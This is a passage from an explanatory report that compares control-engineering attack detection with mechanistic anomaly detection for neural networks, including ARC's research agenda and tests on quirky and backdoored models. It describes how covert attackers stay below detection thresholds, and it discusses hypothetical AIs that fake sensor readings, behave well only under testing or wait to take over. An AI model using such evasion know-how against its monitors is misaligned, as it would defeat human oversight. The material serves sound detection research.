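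The harm also depends on the type of controller. A proportional controller responds only to the current error. In the simulation, an attacker who controlled the actuators could keep the frequency away from 60 Hz indefinitely under this kind of controller. A controller with *integral action* also adds up past errors and keeps increasing its correction until the error is gone. The detector's model includes these corrections, so it predicts that the frequency will return to normal. To remain undetected, the attacker had to keep weakening the attack until it reached zero.

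The temporary deviation can still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators beyond repair. Running several controllers with integral action in parallel can also make a grid unstable.

Integral action may increase the harm from false sensor readings. In the grid simulation, attacks on sensors did the same long-term harm with either controller. But for the laboratory heaters, Umsonst and Sandberg calculated that the worst undetected temperature rise was 9.1 °C with integral action and 4.8 °C without it.

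The attacker first had to learn the controller's internal state by eavesdropping on the measurements. This took five minutes when the controller lacked integral action, but half an hour was not enough when it had integral action, and the attack then set off alarms. One heater still became 14 °C hotter, so the controller's protection depended on the response to those alarms.

### Random watermarks

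Some defences try to keep information from the attacker. In *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009), Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random test signal, now called a *watermark*, to the commands.

Suppose the watermark w(k) changes the tank's inflow by a random amount each minute, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If an attacker replays readings from a period with watermark w′(k), the residual contains the difference w′(k) − w(k). With gauge noise of 0.5 cm, this roughly doubles the residual's variance. The engineer could rarely detect this from a single reading, but can add up squared residuals over time or check whether the residuals correlate with the current watermark.

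The watermark also disturbs the plant. In this example, it keeps the valve constantly moving and makes the water level fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.1 cm. A stronger watermark exposes a replay sooner but causes more wear and larger fluctuations.

Like other test signals, a watermark fails against a covert attacker who can read the commands. It also does not help detect a slow drift added to the real readings, because those readings already contain the right response to the watermark.

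Umsonst and Sandberg tried a related defence on the heaters, adding secret noise to the controller's internal state instead of its output. The attacker could no longer estimate that state exactly, and an attack that the chi-squared test had previously missed now crossed its threshold almost immediately. The heater power became only slightly noisier, though they warn that stronger noise might damage some actuators. This defence would fail if the attacker could read the controller's memory. The experiment continued after the alarm, and the heater still warmed by about 18 °C, as it had without the added noise.

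### Changing the plant

In a *moving-target defence*, the engineer occasionally changes some of the plant's parameters and keeps the new values secret. Suppose the engineer adjusts the tank's outlet so that the tank loses 12% of its surplus each minute instead of 10%, and updates the detector's model to match. A covert attacker who still assumes 10% cuts the inflow by 3 cm a minute. The level eventually falls by 25 cm, but the attacker adds 30 cm to the reading, so the residual settles at 0.6 cm.

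A CUSUM can detect a residual of that size, but only after the level has passed its lower alarm limit, which takes 13 minutes. A larger change to the outlet would expose the attacker sooner, but it would also move the plant further from its preferred operating conditions, and the controller has to work well at every setting. Many plants have no suitable parameter that an engineer can change safely.

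An attacker who can read the commands and measurements may be able to learn the new value from them, so the engineer has to change it again before that happens. The defence hardly affects an attacker who only adds a drift to the gauge. In the example without noise, it reduces the largest error the attacker can cause without crossing a threshold of 0.1 cm from 1.0 to 0.83 cm.

### Protected and additional sensors

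A more direct defence is to protect at least one sensor's signal from tampering, for example with a separate cable or authenticated messages. If the tank has a second gauge protected in this way, the detector can compare the two readings. With a threshold of 0.1 cm and no noise, the false reading can be wrong by at most 0.1 cm instead of 1.0 cm. This limit holds even if the tank has no outlet.

Huisman and colleagues give a general condition for limiting the error in the estimated state during an undetected attack. The sensors that the attacker does not control must reveal every part of the state that would not return to normal by itself. A tank with an outlet meets this condition even if the attacker controls its only gauge, because any excess liquid drains away. A tank without an outlet needs at least one gauge that the attacker does not control.

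Extra sensors cost money, and Ghaeini and colleagues note that older industrial systems often cannot use modern cryptography. Engineers may therefore have to choose which sensors to protect. For a four-tank plant, Huisman and colleagues calculated a bound on how far an undetected attacker could push the plant and its controller. The bound was about 1.3 for an attack on one upper tank's gauge and about 85,000 for an attack on one lower tank's gauge. This suggests protecting the lower gauges first, but the ranking depends on the controller, which did not use the upper gauges.

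Authentication protects a sensor's messages but not the sensor, so it does not stop someone who physically tampers with the gauge or an insider authorized to recalibrate it. Protected level gauges may also fail to reveal a harmful actuator attack if its effects do not reach them.

### Outvoting corrupted sensors

*Secure state estimation* requires a limit on how many sensors are corrupted, but not knowledge of which ones. If three meters measuring the same quantity read 12, 10 and 10, and at most one is corrupted, the median gives the correct value. For a plant with several state variables, the estimator looks for a state history that fits the readings of all but a few sensors.

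Without noise, an estimator can tolerate q corrupted sensors only if any two different states produce different readings in at least 2q + 1 sensors. If two states differed in only 2q sensors, an attacker could change half of those readings to match the wrong state. Each state would then disagree with q sensors, and the estimator could not distinguish the two states. Three meters measuring the same quantity can therefore tolerate one corrupted meter, and five can tolerate two.

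With analytical redundancy, the sensors don't all have to measure the same thing, but the method can take a lot of computation. There are 15,504 ways to choose five corrupted sensors out of 20, although a good algorithm may not have to check them all.

The method fails when the attacker controls more sensors than the engineer allowed for. If two of three meters are corrupted, for example, their readings can override the correct one. Even within the limit, the attacker can introduce errors small enough to look like noise. The basic method also assumes that the plant receives the recorded commands, so it needs changes to handle attacks on actuators.

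### A controller that uses other sensors

The defences above either help detect an attack or keep false readings from affecting the estimate. Huisman and colleagues (2025) instead reduce the damage an attack does while it is undetected. They start from the fact that a controller can often calculate the same command in several ways, because the plant's physics links different measurements. These calculations agree in a healthy plant without noise, but a false reading affects them differently.

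To find a better version of an existing controller, they replace its internal state ρ with

ρ̄ = ρ + F x₁,

where x₁ is the part of the plant's state that the sensors measure directly. The matrix F determines how much the controller relies on each sensor. F has to satisfy a condition that lets the controller run on the available measurements without changing its normal behaviour. An optimisation then chooses the F that gives the smallest bound on the states an undetected attacker can reach.

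For the four tanks, this reduced the bound by 11 to 16% in most of the cases considered, but by less than 1% for an attack on one upper gauge. The bound is a sum of squared distances, so a 16% reduction corresponds to distances only about 8% shorter. In a simulated attack on the gauge of one lower tank, two tanks stayed closer to their normal levels than before, but the other two moved slightly further away.

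The method also needed gauges on all four tanks, while the original controller used only two. Engineers have to choose F for a particular set of vulnerable sensors, and that F may be a poor choice if the attacker controls other sensors. If the plant lacks suitable extra measurements, the only permitted F is zero, which leaves the original controller unchanged.

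## What takes the place of the plant model in a neural network?

Every detector described so far relies on a model of the plant, which an engineer derives from physics or fits to recordings. For a neural network, researchers need a model other than the network's own weights. The weights already describe exactly what the network computes, so predictions made from them would always match its behavior and leave no discrepancy to detect.

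### Matching the parts

The table pairs the main terms of fault detection with their closest counterparts in a neural network. None of the work on mechanistic anomaly detection described below makes this comparison with control engineering, so the pairings are this report's interpretation, and others are possible.

| Fault detection | In the tank | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Tank, valve and gauge | The trained network, with fixed weights |
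| Recorded signals | Commands and readings | Inputs, outputs and every number computed in between |
| Model of the healthy plant | The tank equation | An explanation of a stated behaviour |
| Fault-free recordings | Normal running | The trusted set |
| Residual | Reading minus prediction | The part of an output that the explanation does not cover |
| Fault | A leak or a stuck gauge | A mechanism that matters now but hardly mattered on the trusted set, such as camera tampering |
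| Disturbance | Rain | Harmless novelty, such as a new way of guarding the diamond |

In some ways a network is easier to monitor than a tank. Researchers can record all its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, so they never have to estimate a hidden state. They also have no gauge noise to average out.

The analogy is weaker in the row for faults. A leak changes the tank, so the equation for the intact tank no longer holds. But a network's weights stay the same when it processes an unusual input, so the mechanism behind a suspicious output was already in those weights.

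### An exact model has no residual

If a monitor uses a copy of the network's weights as its model, it gives the copy the same input as the network and subtracts one output from the other. Both computations are identical, so the residual is zero for every input, whether the diamond is safe or somebody has tampered with the cameras.

A copy of the weights includes every mechanism in the network, wanted or unwanted. The half-blocked outlet pipe caused a similar problem, because a model fitted to recordings of the blocked pipe included the blockage.

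For the residual to be useful, the explanation should therefore cover only the mechanisms behind the network's normal behaviour, so that an output driven by any other mechanism produces a nonzero residual. The residual is always zero if the explanation omits too little, and it is nonzero even on ordinary inputs if the explanation omits too much, as happens when a plant model is inaccurate.

### Christiano's procedure

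ARC's 2022 post proposes a rule for what to leave out. It assumes that researchers already have an explanation of some behaviour on the trusted set, and that this explanation consists of separate mechanisms. They can then pick some of the mechanisms, ignore the others, and calculate how much of the behaviour this *sub-explanation* covers. A few of the mechanisms may be bad ones, such as tampering that slipped into the trusted set, and nobody knows which. The procedure has four steps:

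1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for on the trusted set.
2. Keep every sub-explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour there.
3. For a new input, calculate how much of the output each of these sub-explanations explains, and take the smallest amount.
4. Flag the input if that amount is too small.

If the bad mechanisms account for less than ε, the good ones cover more than 1 − ε, so step 2 keeps the sub-explanation that contains exactly the good ones. The smallest amount in step 3 is at most what this sub-explanation explains. So if the good mechanisms explain little of an output, that output gets a low score, even though nobody has identified the good mechanisms.

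Suppose a network's output is f = a + b, where a and b vary independently across inputs. Both have mean zero, a has a variance of 1, and b has a variance of 0.01. The variance of f is then 1.01, of which a contributes 99% and b 1%.

With ε = 2%, a sub-explanation must cover 98% of the variance. The quantity a does this by itself, and so do a and b together. With ε = 0.5%, a sub-explanation must cover 99.5%, which only a and b together can do.

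| Input (a, b) | Output | Explained by a alone | Explained by a and b | Verdict at ε = 2% | Verdict at ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | passes | passes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | flagged | passes |

The output for the first input is unusual, at three standard deviations from the mean, but *a* explains all of it, as in the case where the operator opens the tank's valve. The output for the second input is ordinary, at one standard deviation from the mean, but *a* explains none of it, just as the shut inlet could not explain the frozen gauge's steady reading.

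If the explanation consists of a alone, the residual is b, the part of the output left unexplained. Its standard deviation on the trusted set is 0.1, so a value of 1 is ten times its usual size. With ε = 0.5%, the explanation must also include b, so the residual is zero for every input, as it was for the copied weights.

The size of the unexplained part matters as well as its share of the output. The input (0, 0.1) is ordinary, yet a explains none of its output. In about 6% of trusted inputs, b is larger than a, so a detector that used only the share would raise many false alarms. Comparing b with its usual size avoids most of them.

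### Choosing ε

In this example, the detector catches the second input only if ε is larger than b's share, which is about 1%. A hidden mechanism that never operates on the trusted set has a share of zero there, so any positive ε is large enough. A larger ε helps if the trusted set was prepared less carefully, but it also lets the procedure drop more of the good mechanisms.

Christiano gives an extreme case of this, in which ε is one in a billion and the diamond normally looks stable for a billion different and equally important reasons. If only one of those reasons applies to a new input, the procedure can drop that reason and will flag the input. He considers such false alarms manageable because researchers could make ε smaller or ask the AI for plans that rely on a more typical mixture of reasons.

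A more serious requirement is that mechanisms should be defined so that choosing a sub-explanation is like choosing terms from a sum. If "a, except on this particular input" counted as a mechanism, it would cover almost all of the trusted set and explain nothing about the new input. The same exception could be made for any input, so the detector would flag everything.

### What the example does not show

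A statistical detector could also catch the second input if it had access to a and b. A *density model*, which learns which combinations of values are common, would flag (0, 1) because b is ten standard deviations from its mean. So the example does not prove that monitoring a network requires explanations.

The two methods give different results for the input (10, 0). A density model rates it exactly as unlikely as (0, 1), because a is now ten standard deviations from its mean. The explanation still attributes the whole output to a, so Christiano's procedure does not flag it. This is an advantage only if a is still harmless at such a large value. The tank equation had the same limitation, since it could account for a record surge only if it still held at that level.

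Both methods miss a bad cause upstream of a. Suppose a is the sum of two earlier quantities, c for a real diamond and d for a forged picture. An explanation that begins at a treats a value of 3 the same whether it came from c or d. To detect the forgery, the explanation has to begin far enough upstream to separate c from d, and d's share on the trusted set has to be less than ε.

### Heuristic arguments and causal scrubbing

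In the example, the split into a and b was given. In a network with billions of weights, finding such a split is most of the problem. Researchers have proposed several kinds of explanation that might provide one.

ARC's candidate is the *heuristic argument*, a deductive estimate of a property of a computation in which quantities are treated as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For f = a + b, treating a and b as independent and adding their variances gives 1.01. If the true variance were 1.11, the argument would be missing something, such as a covariance of 0.05 between a and b. *Cumulant propagation* applies this idea to a network one layer at a time, tracking averages, variances, covariances and more complex statistics. The terms it adds up are natural candidates for the mechanisms that a sub-explanation can keep or drop.

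The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such estimates *mechanistic*, a word it has not yet defined precisely. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the main rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. In its example from number theory, a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

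Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of these 2³⁰ numbers at random and finds that 530 are +1 and 470 are −1. The sampling estimate of the overall average is 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimate is based on the assumption that the unchecked numbers average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones, so it is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. This caution about generalizing from samples matters for AI safety because a network might behave well in every test only because it is being tested.

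*Causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter. Researchers replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other inputs and check whether the network still behaves the same way. If the hypothesis is that only a matters, they replace b with its value from another trusted input. On the trusted set, this typically changes the output by about 0.14, which is small compared with the output's standard deviation of 1. The output stays near 3 for the input (3, 0) but drops from 1 to about 0 for (0, 1), so the hypothesis fails on the second input and a detector could flag it.

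Testing one hypothesis takes fairly little compute, because it only requires running the network again with some numbers replaced. Finding a good hypothesis is much harder. If a network has 1,000 parts and each either matters or doesn't, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possibilities. ARC regards causal scrubbing as a plausible alternative to heuristic arguments but expects similar difficulties with both.

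### Attribution to trusted examples

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid having to write down an explanation. They ask how far the trusted examples can account for the network's response to a new input, and they measure this with *influence functions*, which describe how two examples depend on the same weights. Their method uses the *loss*, a number that is high when a network does badly on an example. It works as follows:

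1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by nudging its weights at random, favouring copies that still do well.
2. Record each copy's loss on every trusted example.
3. Record each copy's loss on the new input too, with the original network's answer standing in for the correct one.
4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on each trusted example, and flag the input if the average correlation is low.

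For image classifiers, they sometimes average the correlations within each class of trusted images and take the largest average, because a normal picture of an aeroplane should resemble at least one class, even if it has little in common with the others.

A two-weight network shows why this could work. Suppose the output is w₁ times a "wing" signal plus w₂ times a "trigger" signal, and trusted pictures of aeroplanes contain wings but no trigger. The losses on the trusted pictures then depend only on w₁, so they change together when it is nudged. If an attacker's picture contains only the trigger, its loss depends only on w₂. Because the two weights are nudged independently, the correlation between its loss and the trusted pictures' losses is zero.

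For larger networks, the argument uses a standard approximation for the covariance between two losses:

Cov ≈ gᵀ Σ g′, with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

Here g and g′ are the gradients, which describe how each loss changes as the weights change. H measures how sharply the loss on the trusted set curves in each direction, and β and γ set how far the copies can move from the original. Lyons Keenan and colleagues reason that a hidden mechanism must not harm normal performance, so it should use *flat* directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted examples. Normal mechanisms use the *sharp* directions. If one gradient lies entirely in flat directions and the other entirely in sharp ones, the covariance is zero.

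They acknowledge that real gradients never separate so cleanly. The argument also seems weakest for the case that worries Christiano most, in which a network uses the same parts to answer honestly in training and strategically later. Such a mechanism reuses the normal weights, so it may not lie in flat directions.

This method has been run on networks much larger than those ARC can explain, including a language model with eight billion weights. It needs many runs of the network and gradient calculations, whereas detectors that inspect activations typically need a single run. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a detector that needs less computation for the first check and their own for confirmation. How well the method works on larger models is an open question. The method also requires examples on which the network's mechanisms are trustworthy, and correct outputs alone do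 not guarantee that.

Influence functions produce a measure of similarity and do not divide an output into parts. Christiano's procedure needs such a division, so influence functions cannot simply replace heuristic arguments in it.

### When something new is also something good

All of these detectors treat unfamiliar mechanisms as suspicious, but people often want an AI to do something new. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted example, and an AI then stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond stays on camera for a reason absent from the trusted set. Christiano accepts that a detector might treat this defence with as much suspicion as sensor tampering.

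Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano at ARC, discussed this objection in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth and people want an AI to find a drastic new way to deflect it, but the AI might also see the emergency as its chance to rebel. Filan doubted that any notion of a mechanism could separate the two responses. A definition broad enough to count an AI that learns chess as reasoning the way it always has would also count an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over and finally gets one.

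Xu considers the problem manageable when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set. After a million trusted samples, anything that has never occurred should be roughly a one-in-a-million event, so flagging it would cause few false alarms. That is true of any single mechanism, but the probabilities of many rare mechanisms can add up. If 1,000 mechanisms each appeared once in the million samples, the chance that the next input uses a mechanism not yet seen is about one in a thousand.

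Detection is harder when the world changes. Suppose an AI checks the date before every action and plans to attack on day 50, but its training covers only the first 40 days. Xu says an explanation of its good behaviour would have to include the fact that this check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result is different, and the detector raises an alarm before anyone knows what the AI is about to do. But the same rule would also flag a harmless AI that encountered the year 2024 for the first time.

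This result is better than recordings alone could give. The tank's engineer could learn nothing from a signal that never varied, but the date check is visible in the network's weights even if its result never changes. The false alarm has the same origin, though, because the explanation doesn't show which constants matter.

According to ARC's post, an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still achieve things that no human could, and supervising flagged cases more closely may be enough if the goal is to catch deception. The second point depends on alarms being rare, because closely supervising every unfamiliar situation would soon become impractical.

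### Two sensors and the rain

Christiano's more ambitious reply changes what the detector has to explain. Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be in the vault for any reason. To separate the two, they add a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond.

Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so the camera and the plate each indicate it half the time. If their readings were independent, both would indicate it in 25% of cases. Both do so in 50%, because the diamond causes both readings. The detector checks whether this agreement has its normal cause.

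The procedure keeps the sub-explanations that cover at least 1 − ε of the agreement on the trusted set and also account separately for each sensor's report on the new input. Among these, it searches for the one that explains the least of the agreement.

With the clever defence, any explanation of the camera's picture must include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. Explaining the trusted set already requires the link from a safe diamond to the sensors agreeing. Together these explain why the sensors agree, so the input passes.

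When the robber tampers, a sub-explanation can include the faked picture and the faked weight but leave out the link from tampering to their agreement, because that link contributed almost nothing on the trusted set. The sub-explanation then accounts for each report but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the input.

Control engineers do something similar when they cancel a disturbance. With gauges on two tanks in a row, rain falling into the first tank did not affect the residual for the second, because the extra water reached both gauges by the normal route. The clever defence corresponds to the rain. Both methods need a spare measurement. A single gauge on an open tank gives no usable residual, and Christiano says the problem of novelty does not seem fixable with a single sensor.

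The two methods have similar drawbacks. Cancelling the rain also hid leaks in the first tank. A detector that ignores how the diamond stayed safe would likewise pass a plan that kept it safe by injuring bystanders. A fake diamond with the right appearance and weight might also pass, because it alone would cause both reports. Water was a similar common cause on Flight 888T, where it froze two sensors. More sensors would help if the fake affected them differently from a real diamond.

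An engineer can check from a plant's matrices whether a disturbance can be cancelled. Researchers have no comparable check for the two-sensor proposal, because whether it works depends on the details of explanations that they do not yet have. ARC considered the proposal plausible for simple methods such as cumulant propagation but had mostly set it aside until those details were clearer.

### ARC's programme in 2026

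By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was concentrating on finding explanations and had done little recent work on using them to detect anomalies. The personal account from ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it.

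The main plan is now to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Researchers would watch training, record structure as it appears in the weights, and use it to improve the estimate. This could reveal dangerous behaviour too rare to turn up in any test.

The plan relies on the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a mechanistic method can estimate it at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, also describes this conjecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) offers some support for it, reporting that a method without samples was substantially more efficient than random sampling for one simple type of network.

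However, those networks had random weights and no training. An explanation of a trained network has to capture the structure the network has learned. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm would have to use it. Most other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that humans can follow.

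Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes two bets behind ARC's programme. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the phenomenon, which he gives less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, but thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

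ARC cannot yet explain even very small trained networks. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has only 432 weights. He doubts other interpretability methods could explain these models to the same standard.

In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. That is a reason to try several approaches with low odds, but it does not make this one more likely to work.

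### Can adequate explanations be found?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that researchers can find the explanations they need. ARC took the criticism seriously, and *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommended it to readers of ARC's blog.

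Matolcsi's greatest concern is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the names often appeared together in its training text. The political history behind the pairing is not in the weights, so the pairing has to be treated as a brute fact in any explanation of the model. But an explanation that could also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to allow the first and rule out the second.

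A search for explanations that rewards depth could also waste computation on explanations the network never learned. For example, a network might contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. The search could then use all its available compute rediscovering gravity before it finds anything relevant to deception.

Explanations that refer to goals are also risky. People reasonably explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of stocking them. But "a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond" is true both of an AI that guards the diamond and of one that fakes the pictures.

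In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano says that ARC now has a clearer answer to the problem of brute facts. It no longer plans to accept any unexplained fact about pure computation. If a chess program loses its queen, for example, the explanation should predict how much this lowers its chances against a given opponent more accurately than playing out a set of games would. ARC would leave only facts about outside data unexplained, and would prefer simple ones, such as the pairing of "Barack" and "Obama". The claim that a model always behaves well is not simple in this sense, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

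He also thinks that the search no longer requires deciding what is worth explaining. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, should capture everything the network has learned. He agrees that if an AI builds a second AI to do its job, ARC's methods cannot guarantee that the second one is safe.

This reply draws a much clearer line than ARC had before, but only by requiring a complete explanation of everything the network computes. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the programme look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the programme's earlier steps. ARC cannot yet carry out those steps for AlgZoo, so the reply answers the conceptual objection better than the practical one.

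One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious, more collaborative project that would test and improve the assumptions people make when they analyse a network. Someone replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that even a complete explanation would not show which differences matter, because whether an action serves people's intentions depends on facts outside the network. The tank equation likewise doesn't determine whether rain should raise an alarm, so the owner has to decide. Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids part of this problem by checking only whether a mechanism is new, but for the same reason it has trouble with new mechanisms that are harmless.

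Training optimises a network's weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, so a faulty network may mislead its engineers in a way that a worn valve in an ordinary plant would not. According to the personal account from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC plans to record the network's structure as training creates it, but this would not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

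## What have tests of mechanism-level detectors found?

Researchers cannot yet write the explanations that Christiano's procedure needs, so they have tested simpler detectors. Most of these tests use a network deliberately trained to behave in two ways, so researchers know which outputs a detector should flag. The detectors' scores range from almost perfect to no better than guessing, depending largely on the task.

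### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Tokyo but for the wrong reason. They trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of twelve tasks and eight base models.

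The detector's trusted set contains only Alice's questions, and only the easiest quarter of them. The detector then has to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. This is a good feature of the test, because Alice's hard questions are a harmless novelty that should not raise an alarm. The detector works as follows:

1. At each layer of the network, train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to predict Alice's answers.
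2. For any input, collect the outputs of all the probes in a vector x.
3. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors on the trusted set.
4. Score a new input by its *Mahalanobis distance*, √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The square of this distance has the same form as the chi-squared statistic that engineers use for residuals. However, an engineer first subtracts what the model predicts for the plant's actual inputs, while this detector subtracts only an average. The covariance matrix records which probe outputs usually occur together, so the detector is like the tank's outlier detector, which learned from recordings that a shut inlet and a steady level do not occur together. This detector does not model why the network gives a particular answer.

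### What an AUROC of 0.94 means

Mallen and Belrose report an average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

This measure doesn't require an alarm threshold, but anyone using the detector would have to choose one. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.94 means that their averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs would then catch 71% of anomalous ones, and a threshold that flags 0.1% would catch only 19%. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, the first threshold would produce about 70 false alarms for every correct one.

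Mallen and Belrose add that the threshold may be hard to set when the trusted set contains only easy questions. Normal inputs could also score higher when the questions are harder, much as a tank's residual grows when the level moves away from the operating point.

### Varying the names

In the original test, a detector could succeed by recognising the name in the prompt. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, therefore repeated the test with sixteen names for which the model should answer correctly and sixteen for which it should apply the faulty rule. The detector's trusted set used four of the "Alice-like" names, and the test used twelve others. The 2023 method performed significantly worse in this version.

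*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used this harder version to compare many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each detector combines a set of features, which describe what happens inside the network, with a scoring rule, which measures how unusual those features are.

The simplest features are the activations themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as a short list of active features, and one scoring rule counts the features that were never active on the trusted set. *Attribution patching* estimates how much replacing part of the network's activity, for example with its average, would change the answer. Most scoring rules were versions of the Mahalanobis distance or the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

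The table shows results for seven tasks. The 2023 column gives the average over the eight base models. The other columns give the average over the detectors tried in 2025, followed by the best detector in brackets.

| Task | 2023, one name each | Mistral, many names | Llama, many names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
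| Hemisphere of a city | 0.97 | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Population of a city | not tested | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.98 | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.88 | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.78 | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

Detectors did well with both models on arithmetic but not on the other tasks. The figures in brackets are optimistic because an operator without labelled anomalies could not know which detector would perform best.

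Some of the low scores can be explained without faulting the detectors. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little to detect. In the science task, almost all the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, a change that a detector could easily misclassify as an anomaly. But Llama did learn the faulty rule for sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. The population task had an equally extreme change in answers, yet detection worked well on Mistral and failed on Llama.

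Among detectors that used only the trusted set, the best average AUROC over all tasks was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that also used the unlabelled test inputs as a group reached 0.94 and 0.79. EleutherAI suggests that the test inputs may help because Bob always uses the same strategy, so the anomalous inputs resemble one another. They would help less if every anomaly were different, and waiting to collect a group of them would be too late if the detector had to catch the first bad action.

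A more encouraging result comes from questions like the one about Tokyo, where the faulty rule gives the correct answer. On Mistral, a detector using activations and the local outlier factor scored 0.84 on these questions and 0.81 on those where the rule gives a wrong answer. The detector was therefore responding to something other than wrong answers, as a mechanism-level detector should. That could be the faulty rule or the network's memory of which names belong to which group.

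Three of the detectors mostly succeed and fail together, so their agreement is weak evidence. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the sparse-autoencoder count. Attribution patching was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations did not. But simply combining it with activations did not improve the results.

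Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. They also warn that performance could fall to chance on realistic tasks. The evidence supports this caution, because even on these simple tasks, nobody could have predicted the detectors' performance on sentiment from the arithmetic results.

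### Functional attribution on images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution method slightly changes a network's weights and checks whether the losses on new and trusted inputs change together. Their main tests use *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger. The trigger might be a faint pattern in a picture that makes the network label the picture as an aeroplane.

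They first tried to confirm their reasoning about flat and sharp directions on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate all the directions. For ordinary pictures, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradient. For pictures with the trigger it took 1,605, so the backdoor did make more use of flat directions. Their theory predicts successful detection if

R²A > 1.

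R measures how much more the gradients of trusted examples overlap with those of ordinary inputs than with those of triggered inputs. A compares how strongly the losses of triggered and ordinary inputs respond to the nudges. The measured value of R²A was 1.15, which supports the theory, but only by a small margin.

The larger tests used image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks with backdoors. They covered seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, in 25 combinations. The score was the *defence effectiveness rating*,

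DER = (drop in attack success − drop in accuracy + 1)/2,

where a negative drop counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A score of 0.93 could mean that the attack's success rate falls by 93 percentage points and the accuracy on ordinary pictures by 7.

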